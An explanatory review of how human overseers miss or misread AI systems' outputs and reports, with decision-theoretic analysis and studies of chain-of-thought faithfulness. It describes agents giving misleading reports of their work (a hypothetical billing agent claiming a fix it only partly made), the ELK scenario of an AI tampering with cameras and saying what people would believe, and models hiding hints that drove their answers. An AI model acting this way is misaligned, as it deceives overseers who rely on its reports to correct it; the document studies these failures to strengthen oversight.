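# How human overseers misread or miss the outputs, explanations and reports of AI systems

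## What an AI system tells its overseer, and where information is lost

Human oversight of an AI system means monitoring what the system does and stepping in when its behaviour creates a risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, add that oversight has to be deliberate, meaning that an organisation assigns someone to the job, trains them and gives them the power to act. The overseer might be a radiologist who checks the findings of a scan-reading program, or a developer who has handed work to an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a file editor or a browser. Both are overseers because they are responsible for judging the system's work and can accept, correct or stop it.

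Overseers mostly don't watch an AI system work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can review them. Overseers therefore judge largely by what the system sends them. Sometimes bad work gets through because the system's message was false or incomplete. Sometimes the message was fine, but the overseer missed the point or nobody made a quick check elsewhere that would have settled the matter. Which of these happens most is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because information can be lost at many places between the work and the decision.

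### From the repair to the approval

Suppose a company bills its customers monthly, some by card and some by direct debit, and its billing program charges people twice when they change plan mid-month. A manager asks a coding agent to fix this and refund the affected customers. The agent writes a plan: fix the card code, fix the direct-debit code, write and run a refund script, and run the tests. It fixes the card code but never gets to the direct-debit code. It writes the refund script but doesn't run it. Then it starts the tests and sends a message, and the manager approves the work.

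The changed code is the output, which is whatever the system delivers, such as an answer, a recommendation, a document or code. The message also contains an explanation, the system's account of why it gave that output. In this case, the explanation is that the program created one invoice before the plan change and another after it. The rest of the message is a report, the system's account of what it did, checked or found: "Fixed the double charge on plan changes. All tests pass. Refund script written, not yet run." The code can be sound even if the explanation is wrong about the cause, and the report can be misleading even if the explanation is correct, so an overseer has to judge each separately.

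Information can be missing before any message is written, because nobody produced it. The agent never tested a plan change by a direct-debit customer, so no file in the company records that these customers still pay twice.

The record of the work can have gaps too. Suppose the direct-debit tests never started because the bank's test server was down, and so left no line in the log. The test program counts only tests that returned a result, so it displays 212 out of 212 passed. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) reports the same fault in a healthcare practice's scheduling and payroll platform, which an operator without formal software training had built using coding agents. One audit stopped running without producing a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned results, so it left the missing checks out of the total.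 Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup routine had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed. The study shows that software can produce a falsely reassuring number without any deception, though a single platform with one operator can't show how common such gaps are.

Next the agent turns its record into a report, which has to leave most things out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the plans, logs and final messages of coding agents in real developers' sessions. The median session had 59 logged actions and the median report made four claims; on average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. What a report includes matters more than how short it is. The further an agent's work had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log, though the measure is coarse because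 it compares sequences of only six broad types of action. In one session the report said "All tests pass" although the log held only file reads and text searches. In the billing case, "Fixed the double charge on plan changes" is an accurate description of the plan but a poor one of the work. Establishing how often agents misreport their work requires a larger audit.

Overseers can also miss information because of how the screen displays it. The company's review page shows the report in full but collapses the list of changed files under a small arrow. The list has one code file for card payments, the new refund script, and nothing for direct debit. *AgentClick* (2026), which presents a browser tool for reviewing agents' work, reports that current systems hide the sequence of steps by default and show users only the final output. A developer of the coding agent Claude Code, posting on a forum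 as bcherny, explained that one setting hid the model's reasoning text (the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, also called chain of thought) from the interface "since most people don't look at it". In another thread, a user complained of no longer seeing which files the agent was reading, which had helped that user decide when to interrupt. bcherny replied that the file paths were still available in a verbose mode, with further detail behind a key press. The default probably suits most users, who don't look at these details, but makes oversight harder for the few who do.

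The manager has nine other approvals waiting and doesn't click the arrow. Mitchell and colleagues call this pattern approval fatigue, in which people who must keep approving an agent's requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Clicking might not have been enough, either. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, attribute developers' trouble reviewing finished work to their large "cognitive distance" from code that an agent produced.

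The manager misunderstands part of what she does look at. She reads "Refund script written, not yet run" and thinks the refunds will go out tonight.

She also remembers that two direct-debit customers complained last week about paying twice, which is evidence the agent never had. But she gives the complaints too little weight, because the agent's last fifteen repairs held up and the release window closes at five. Even an overseer who weighs the evidence correctly may not act on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), notes that operators may decide not to override a system's output because they fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right.

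### Message errors, reading errors and checking errors

According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring can succeed only if the relevant information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Availability depends on every step from the system's work to the overseer's screen. Detection and interpretation also depend on the overseer, though a bad display can impair both. To work out where the fault lies, it helps to divide the process slightly differently.

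A message error is a fault in what the system sends, in which information is false, missing or too unclear to use. One example is the report's failure to mention direct debit, which no reader, however careful, could have learned about from those three sentences.

A reading error occurs when the message contained the information but the person overlooked it, misunderstood it or weighed it wrongly. The manager's belief about the refunds is a reading error, because the phrase "not yet run" was clear.

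An overseer makes a checking error by failing to seek evidence outside the message when doing so was worth the effort. Unfolding the list of files would have taken ten seconds and could have prevented another month of charging customers twice. Effort matters because an overseer who repeats everything the agent did has no use for the agent. If the only available check had taken two days and nothing had looked wrong, skipping it would have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

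The evidence a person finds when checking is often another output of the same system. If the manager had opened the test results, she would have seen 212 out of 212. The operator in the healthcare case ran into this problem repeatedly. She had separate agents review the code, but Ferris and Bonilla conclude that each added reviewer moved part of the oversight problem instead of removing it, because she then had to judge what the reviewer had observed. She did better by deliberately recreating a known failure to see whether the test caught it.

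When a message is unclear, it can be hard to say whether the reader made an error or the message was inadequate. Suppose the last sentence of the report had been "Refund script committed in dry-run mode". A developer knows that a script in dry-run mode only lists what it would do. A manager may not, though she could find out with a minute's search. The information is present, but how hard it is to extract depends on who is reading and how much time they have. One workable convention is to count a missed fact as a reading error if the intended kind of reader could have extracted it in the time the job allows, and otherwise as a fault in the message. The result then depends on an assumption about the intended reader, which people can reasonably dispute.

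Length can hide a fact just as jargon can. In user studies of an agent that operates a computer, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but consequential errors in a wordy display of the agent's steps. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. So at least in that setting, the effort of extracting information was not the whole problem. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), which proposes a visual map of code changes for developers, makes the related point that getting relevant information at the right time matters more than seeing more information.

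### Automation bias and over-reliance

The literature on these failures uses two terms that are easy to confuse. Automation bias is people's tendency to rely on a system's output because it comes from a system. Over-reliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. Automation bias can cause over-reliance, but so can other things. For example, someone who accepts a false report that gave no sign of being false, when no check was worth making, has over-relied without being biased. A count of wrong acceptances therefore can't, by itself, show whether the problem came from the message or the reader.

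The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with a classification suggested by an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. The wrong suggestion was a message error, but the radiologists also had the image, which they are trained to read, so the case also points to a fault in how they weighed the two. The EDPS also cites the police in Durham, England, who from 2017 used a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. This is weaker evidence of bias, because people should often follow a tool that is often right.

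Poor messages and careless reading may also make each other worse over time. Developers use people's approvals as a signal in training and evaluating models. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, Mitchell and colleagues argue, training can come to reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. This mechanism has been proposed but not measured. If it does occur, problems with the message are much harder to separate from problems with the reader over the life of a product than in a single approval.

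### Who has to change, and who answers for it

The division matters because each kind of failure needs a different repair. Training could not have helped the manager find direct debit in a report that left it out. That failure requires a change to the agent, for instance so that it lists every planned step it did not complete. The folded file list requires a change to the interface. The misread sentence about refunds might call for training, or for fewer approvals in an afternoon. A company that misdiagnoses the failure will pay for a repair that does little. Mitchell and colleagues think the usual mistake is to put almost all the burden of oversight on users, whom companies urge to double-check outputs without giving them the means to do it.

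One contribution to Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the record of a 2025 research seminar, makes an overseer's moral responsibility depend on having both control over the system and access to the relevant facts. On that view, it is harder to hold the manager responsible for what the report concealed than for the sentence she misread. The EDPS also warns that human involvement should not become a way to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

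Under the EU's AI Act, the provider that develops a high-risk system works out the oversight measures, and the deployer that uses it assigns people with the competence, training and authority to carry them out. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the system to reach the deployer in a form that lets those people understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Correct interpretation is therefore partly the responsibility of whoever designs the system.

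None of this applies yet, because an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, creditworthiness and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so an agent that repairs billing code would probably fall outside it. Systems already in use by the relevant date stay exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amending law also softened a duty that directly affects readers. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff were literate in AI, and now they only have to take measures to support it.

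### What different kinds of evidence hold fixed

Theory offers a way to calculate how much of a loss is due to the message and how much to the reader, given assumptions about what an ideal reader could have done. Empirical studies differ mainly in what they hold constant.

Researchers test a model's explanations by changing something in its input and checking whether its stated reasoning reflects the change. Audits of an agent's reports compare them with the log of its actions. Both methods can find errors in the message, but they don't test how a reader understands it, so they cannot show whether a competent overseer would have been misled.

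Experiments on readers hold the message constant. The researchers know which answers or explanations are wrong and control who sees what, so they can trace differences in judgement to the people or to the wording. However, their messages may contain kinds of errors that real systems don't make, or contain errors more or less often than real systems do. A smaller group of experiments lets both the message and the reader vary, and follows information from the system to the final decision. Trials of remedies change something about either the message or the reader and keep everything else the same.

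Workplace studies and accident reports control almost no variables, so they are poor at separating causes. But they cover overseers who have queues, deadlines and something to lose.

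## Theory: separating faults in the message from faults in the reading

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, measures the value of information by how much it improves someone's choices. This offers a way to divide the loss when oversight goes wrong. Suppose three people face the same cases, and the same choices have the same consequences for each of them. The first knows the truth about every case. The second, the ideal reader, has only the system's message but takes in everything it contains and makes the best choice it allows. The third is the real overseer. The message gap is how much more the ideal reader loses than the fully informed person. This loss is due to the message, because more careful reading would not have reduced it. The reader gap is how much more the real overseer loses than the ideal reader, and it comes from something that went wrong after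 the message arrived.

A group around Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman at Northwestern University has developed the method, first for charts and then for AI advice. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) explains it with a decision about salting a car park. Salting on a night that stays above freezing loses 10 points, and failing to salt before a frost loses 100, so salting is worthwhile once the chance of frost passes roughly one in ten. The expected low is always 5°C, but some forecasts are less certain than others, so the chance of frost ranges from under 1% to about 16%. A chart that shows only the expected temperature is accurate but looks the same every night, so the ideal reader never salts and loses 7.96 points a night on average, the same as with no chart. If the chart also shows the uncertainty, the ideal reader salts on the riskier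 nights and loses an average of 5.69.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks, and 100 of the results are defective. Checking a task takes a person one hour and fixes any defect. An uncaught defect wastes eight hours. The agent's report flags 105 tasks as doubtful, of which 60 are defective and 45 are sound.

| Who decides | Tasks checked | Defects missed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
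| Someone with full information | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Ideal reader of the report | 105 | 40 | 425 |
| Real overseer | 50 | 70 | 610 |
| Ideal decision-maker with no report | 0 | 100 | 800 |

Checking a task reduces the expected loss when the chance of a defect is above one in eight. The chance is 60 in 105, or 57%, among the flagged tasks, so the ideal reader checks them all. It is about 4.5% among the other 895, so the ideal reader doesn't check those and accepts missing 40 defects. The ideal reader's total loss is 425, with 105 from the checks and 320 from the missed defects. The real overseer checks only 50 of the flagged tasks and repairs 30 defects, for a total loss of 610.

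She therefore loses 510 more than someone with full information, 325 from the message gap and 185 from the reader gap. The message gap is larger even though she ignored more than half of the warnings. The report could have reduced her loss by 375 compared with having no report, and she still got about half of that reduction.

The reader gap combines several kinds of error. She may have overlooked some flags, which is a reading error, or noticed them and not bothered to check, which is a checking error. Wu and colleagues separate the two by asking what an outsider could infer from a person's choices. They call a failure to tell cases apart belief loss, and a failure to act well on those distinctions optimisation loss. Someone who salts the car park on every safe night and no risky one has told the charts apart perfectly but acted on them backwards, which is optimisation loss.

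*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) makes a different division for people who receive an AI recommendation. It measures how often the person follows the AI when the two disagree. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The same distinction applies to the overseer's 50 checks. Picking 50 flagged tasks at random would have caught 28 or 29 defects on average, and she caught 30, so she chose about as well as the report allowed but checked too few. If she had spread her 50 checks at random over all 1,000 tasks, she would have caught about five defects and lost 810, slightly worse than ignoring the report and checking nothing.

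This distinction changed how Guo and colleagues interpreted earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with AI help, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had led them to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agreed that people accepted the AI's answers too often, but found that this hurt their performance much less than choosing poorly which answers to accept, so telling them to trust the AI less would have missed the main problem. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, asking people for their own judgement first brought how much they relied on the AI closer to the ideal but made them slightly worse at telling when to rely on it.

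Guo and colleagues also note that an explanation can't change an ideal reader's choice if that reader already has the whole case and the AI's recommendation, because the explanation adds no new information. It can only help by making real people better at reading what they already have. This applies to a radiologist with the scan on the screen, but not to a manager reading an agent's account of work that nobody watched, because the account may be her only source for much of what she needs.

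### When a missed defect costs more

The division of blame depends on the stakes as well as on what the agent and the overseer do. Suppose each missed defect causes a loss of 12 instead of 8. Without a report, the overseer would now do best to check everything, which loses 1,000 but lets no defects through. With the report, the ideal reader checks only the flagged tasks and loses 585, so the reader is better off, but the delivered work is worse because it contains 40 missed defects.

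*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) uses a model of rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of looking further against the effort. In this model, advice can make final decisions worse even when the person has no bias, because it can remove the reason to look further without being good enough to replace what the person would have found. So if people check less after a company introduces an AI system, that alone is not evidence of laziness or misplaced trust. The paper recommends measuring what people look up as well as what they decide.

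If each missed defect adds more than about 22.4 to the loss, the unflagged tasks are worth checking too, because missing the 40 defects among those 895 tasks would lose more than making 895 checks. Leaving those tasks unchecked was correct when the loss per miss was 8, but it is now a checking error. When the loss per miss is 30, the ideal reader checks all 1,000 tasks and loses 1,000, while an overseer who still makes the same 50 checks loses 2,150. The message gap is 900 and the reader gap is 1,150, so most of the blame now falls on the overseer, although she and the agent have behaved exactly as before.

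### Sensitivity and willingness to raise an alarm

Signal detection theory describes how people make yes-or-no judgements from unclear evidence, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to overseers who must spot errors in a system's outputs. They distinguish sensitivity, how well someone can tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from response bias, how readily that person reports an error given some evidence of one. Two overseers may miss the same number of errors for different reasons. One can't tell faulty outputs from sound ones, while the other can but wants to be very sure before objecting. More training in the subject might help the first, while the second may need different incentives or a boss who doesn't punish false alarms.

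The usual measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. The report in the worked example flags 60% of the defective tasks and 5% of the sound ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. If the agent had the same sensitivity but raised an alarm on weaker evidence, so that it flagged 80% of the defective tasks, then on the standard assumptions it would also flag about 15% of the sound ones. The ideal reader would check many more tasks, but the loss would fall from 425 to about 371, which is close to the best possible at this sensitivity. So about 54 of the original message gap of 325 comes from the agent's threshold for raising an alarm being too high. The remaining 271 comes from its limited ability to tell good work from bad, which no change in reporting style would fix.

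How readily an overseer should raise an alarm also depends on how common errors are. If fewer than about 12 of the 1,000 tasks were defective, with flags of the same quality and a miss still as bad as eight checks, most flags would be false and the ideal reader would ignore all of them. Errors are often this rare in practice. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks contain what the searcher is looking for. A miss in those jobs is far worse than eight checks, so ignoring the alarms would still be wrong. But an overseer's reluctance to act can't be called a fault until someone has compared it with the error rate and the stakes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about accepting recommendations. A neutral attitude works best when the person and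 the AI are about equally accurate, but when the AI is more accurate, it is better to lean towards accepting.

Accuracy scores can hide faults in the reading. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI models as reviewers of restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The reviewers were always shown the evidence of the fault. The researchers varied only how thorough the recommending system's account of its checks appeared, and whether each piece of evidence named its restaurant. The models rejected at least 99% of the faulty recommendations however detailed the account was. But with more detail they also rejected more of the sound ones, and in the most susceptible model the rate rose from 58% to 96%. Naming the restaurant in each piece of evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it, while two of the five models were barely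 affected. The models therefore did worse as reviewers without missing more faults, though human overseers may well react differently to apparent thoroughness.

Sensitivity depends on working conditions as well as the person, since a bad display or too little time can lower it, as Gaube and colleagues note. Unfairness adds a further difficulty, according to Langer and colleagues, because someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and misses.

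### Silence as bad news

Readers can also learn from what a message leaves out. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the classic argument for this in 1981. Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods, on a scale from 1 to 5, and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent. Sellers with a 5 will prove it. Buyers can then infer that silent sellers have a 4 at best, so sellers with a 4 also gain by proving it, and the same reasoning applies to the 3s and the 2s. Only sellers with a 1 have nothing to gain by proving it, so buyers should assume that any silent seller has a 1.

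Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a laboratory game to test whether people treat silence as bad news. As expected, senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. But many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' actions accurately on average, and their predictions were closely related to how much they withheld. The need for feedback is worrying for oversight, because an overseer who approves an incomplete report may learn of the omission only months later, or never.

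The argument applies only partly to AI systems, because it assumes that the sender knows the facts, can prove them without effort or expense, and wants to look good. An agent may leave a test out of its report because it never considered running it, or just to keep the report short. Agents' reports omit most of what the agents did, so an overseer who treated every omission as bad news would never approve anything. An omission is informative only where the system would normally have reported the missing item.

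Suppose the agent never flags anything. It usually ends its account of a task with "tested with every payment method", but it leaves this line out for the same 105 tasks as before. The ideal reader knows the agent's habits, notices the missing line and again loses 425. An overseer who doesn't notice checks nothing and loses 800, and the method assigns the whole difference of 375 to the reader gap. This seems harsh, since most people would say the agent should have written something clearer.

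### Who is responsible for a message that is hard to read

The verdict is harsh because the ideal reader reads without effort. A warning on page 40 is worth as much to such a reader as one in the first line, so the reader gap includes the losses caused by bad writing. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, calculate the same difference between ideal and real readers but attribute it to the model's wording. They call it rhetorical misalignment, meaning that a model presents information in a way that leads people to worse decisions than the information would support.

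One way to separate faults in the message from faults in the reading is to keep the information fixed and change the wording. If people do better with the new version, the original wording caused part of what looked like a reading fault. Cheng and colleagues tried something close to this with simulated readers. They gave several models the same medical facts to write up, then had another language model answer exam questions from each text, either as a careful reasoner or as someone with common human biases. The biased reader did at most 0.8 percentage points worse with texts from the five larger models, but 3 to 6.4 points worse with texts from three small ones. So wording mattered, mainly for the small models, though simulated biases may not match human ones.

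They also ran an experiment with 162 people who reported medical training. On average across the models, participants changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 2.81% of cases after reading an AI analysis. The experiment didn't include a neutral version of each analysis, so we can't tell how many of those changes the wording caused.

### Systems that learn to say what people would believe

In the cases so far, better reading or clearer writing could recover at least some of the information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a situation in which neither would help. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It has learned to predict what the cameras will show, and it chooses actions that lead to footage people like. It can get such footage by keeping the diamond safe or by tampering with the cameras. A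 system that can plan the tampering presumably has some internal representation that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to get the system to report this.

The obvious approach is to ask the system questions and reward the answers that people judge correct. The system could learn to earn that reward either by reporting what its own model of the world implies or by predicting what a person watching the footage would believe and saying that. The two methods give different answers only when people are fooled, and in those cases people can't mark the answers correctly. If the training data includes any such cases, a system that says what people would believe will score higher, because the honest answer looks wrong to the person marking it.

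The overseer learns nothing from such a system's report that she wouldn't have concluded anyway. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the general point that what matters is the combined value of the AI's signal and the person's own information, not the value of the signal alone. In the worked example, a system like this would flag only the tasks the overseer already suspected. If she suspected none in particular, even the ideal reader would again have a loss of 800, and all of the loss beyond that under full information would be due to the message. That loss would still result partly from earlier reading errors by the people who marked the training answers. Rewarding approved answers therefore doesn't rule out this outcome, though the argument doesn't establish how often real systems learn to behave this way.

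### What the ideal reader is allowed to know

The method's biggest weakness is that someone has to decide what the ideal reader knows. In the worked example, the ideal reader knew that 57% of flagged tasks and 4.5% of unflagged ones were defective. The report didn't contain those figures, and a real overseer may have no way to learn them.

Suppose each missed defect adds 30 to the overseer's loss and each check adds 1, and the agent's supplier has told her that only 1 in 100 unflagged tasks is defective. By that figure, checking an unflagged task prevents an average loss of only 0.3, so an ideal reader who believes it doesn't check those tasks and loses 1,305. An ideal reader who knows the true rate checks everything and loses 1,000. If the overseer loses 2,150, as before, the reader gap is 845 by the supplier's figure and 1,150 by the true one. The difference of 305 is either the overseer's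 fault for not checking or the supplier's for misinforming her, and the data on her decisions can't show which.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers may call people's decisions biased only if the participants had enough information to work out the best choice. Participants need to know how the researchers will score their answers. They also need to know how common each outcome is and how it relates to what they see, or else be told the probabilities directly. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flaws in human judgement, only 10 met this standard in at least one of their conditions. People in the other 29 may well have judged badly, but those studies can't distinguish bad judgement from reasonable guesses about missing information.

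*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 physicians and final-year medical students assessed heart sounds with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of recordings from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%, and only one in eight reported noticing the decline without a prompt. How badly they misread the system depends on what an ideal reader is assumed to know. An ideal reader who knew the true figures would have reversed every recommendation in the last block and got every answer right, and the participants did very poorly by comparison. If the ideal reader instead took the 96% as settled, she would have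 accepted most of the wrong recommendations too, which suggests that the false assurance caused most of the harm. The fairest comparison is probably with someone who starts out believing the 96% but becomes suspicious as the recommendations conflict with what she hears. How quickly she should stop trusting the system depends on how well she can judge heart sounds herself, and on how sure she can be of that ability.

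## Tests of whether a model's stated reasoning shows what drove its answer

An overseer usually has no separate record of what led to a model's answer, so she can't check the model's explanation against it. Researchers address this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning text mentions it.

These tests show that models often leave out of their stated reasoning something that changed their answer. How often they do this is much less certain, because the measured rate depends on the model, the hint and what the researchers count as a mention of it.

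### How the hint test works

The researcher asks the model a question, then asks the same question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the model's answer changes from A to B, she assumes that the hint caused the change. She keeps only the questions where the answer changed to the hinted option. The model's faithfulness score is the proportion of these questions where the reasoning text mentions the hint.

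Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with and without a hint. Its answer moves to the hinted option on 300 of them, and its reasoning mentions the hint in 180 of those cases, so it scores 60%. A second model moves to the hinted option on only 50 questions and mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, so it scores 20%. Despite its much lower score, the second model followed a hint without mentioning it on only 40 questions, compared with 120 for the first. These counts are more useful than the scores to an overseer who wants to know how often a model's answer will depend on something its reasoning doesn't mention.

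Models also change their answers by chance. Suppose that either model, asked the same question twice without a hint, gives a different answer on 60 questions in 1,000, and that a third of the new answers are the hinted option. About 20 of each model's apparent responses to the hint would then be chance changes, with no influence from the hint to disclose. Excluding them raises the first model's score only from 60% to 64%, but the second model's from 20% to 33%. Scores are therefore least reliable for models that hints rarely sway.

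Researchers account in different ways for the chance that a model would have given the hinted answer without the hint. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training method for more faithful reasoning, uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The questions are also open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tests three small models with a method that takes more computation. It runs each question 200 to 500 times with and without each hint to measure how much the hint changes the chance that the model picks an option.

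### Results from 2023 to 2026

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that suggesting an answer in the prompt could change a language model's answer even though its step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave hints to two reasoning models, which had been trained to write out long reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they disclosed this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

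*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, and hints added as text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The reasoning text acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted this rate poorly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 figure, but this doesn't show that models have become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the criterion for a mention was broader, and the provider may have updated the model.

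The kind of hint mattered about as much as the model. The lowest score, 35.5%, was for a false reminder that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The professor's opinion scored 53.9%, and a hint presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key scored 79.4%. The models thus mentioned the less remarkable influences least often. This is a problem for overseers because opinions are much more common in ordinary work than unauthorised access to answers.

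Agents also pick up information from emails, documents and web pages that the overseer may never have seen. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people take sides, along with evidence of the user's preference. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as a browser history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

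The researchers then checked whether the reasoning text recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, it did so less often when the evidence came through a tool than in a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Users are much less likely to suspect the influence of an email that the agent opened on its own than of an opinion they stated themselves, and the reasoning text was least informative when the evidence came from such a source.

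The evidence for the newest commercial models is harder to put into a single number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a variant in which a second model reads the reasoning text and judges whether the planted information changed the answer. The score also penalises false alarms, so the second model can't do well by flagging every answer. Averaged over this and related tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text was less revealing than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it was shorter and more often almost empty.

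On a set of health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra's reasoning was still less revealing than its predecessor's when OpenAI compared texts of similar length. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification for them. Astra's final answers, however, cited the opinion more often than its predecessor's did.

### What counts as mentioning the hint

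When there are thousands of reasoning texts, a program usually decides whether each one acknowledges the hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A search for telltale phrases gave an overall score of 74.4%. The score rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also judged the cases that the search had missed. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 69.7% when asked whether the answer depended on the hint.

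The methods disagreed much more about the professor's opinion than these averages show. The search and panel together scored the models at 97.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored them at 53.9%. In 883 of the 2,034 cases, only the search and panel counted the text as faithful, and in two cases only Claude Sonnet 4 did. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but the methods disagreed about whether a mention is enough when the text goes on to present the answer as the model's own work.

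Either standard can be reasonable. A passing mention may be enough for an overseer who already doubts the professor. If she wants to know whether the answer would have been the same without the professor, she needs the stricter standard. Young compared the methods only with each other, so the results don't show which is closer to what a person would conclude from the text.

The choice of method can also reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 98.9% of the hints it followed when judged by search and panel, which placed it first of the 12 models, but 68.3% when judged by Claude Sonnet 4, which placed it seventh. It followed hints in 1,308 cases and Seed-1.6-Flash in 612. By Claude Sonnet 4's judgments, Qwen3.5-27B therefore followed a hint without acknowledging it about 415 times and Seed-1.6-Flash about 369 times. By search and panel, the figures are about 14 and 385.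 A company that wanted the model with fewer unacknowledged hints would choose Seed-1.6-Flash on the first pair of figures and Qwen3.5-27B on the second.

Comparisons within one study, using one method, are more reliable. When Gema and colleagues rescored their transcripts with a different judge model, every model's disclosure rate rose and some models changed rank, but the main findings stayed the same. The evidence that models disclose tool results less often than they disclose user messages is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular disclosure rate.

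*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports tests of 11 leading models in December 2025, in which the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 20.7% of trials (2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5). This figure counts every trial, including those where the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. Leaving out a hint that had no influence on the answer doesn't make the reasoning unfaithful, so the 20.7% can't be compared with Young's scores, which use a different denominator.

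When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of trials. Mehta concludes that they had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. That conclusion is too strong, because the follow-up question told the models what to look for. A "yes" shows that a model could find the hint when prompted, but it is weak evidence that the model noticed the hint while answering the original question.

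In another condition, Mehta told models in advance to report any hints, and the program counted 68.2% of their replies to questions without hints as reporting one. That figure is also doubtful, because the program looked for words such as "hint" and "notice" and may have counted replies stating that there were no hints.

### Faithful reasoning that never names the hint

A common objection to the hint test is that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose a hint towards B leads a model to examine B first, and the model then answers B because it finds a plausible argument for it. If the reasoning text gives the argument but not why the model started with B, the account is incomplete but not false, and an overseer who checks the argument may still find any mistake in it.

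Now suppose the model settles on B as soon as it reads the hint, then writes an argument that plays no part in its choice. Finding a flaw in that argument wouldn't reveal why the model chose B. Both cases get the same score on the hint test, although the second is much worse for oversight.

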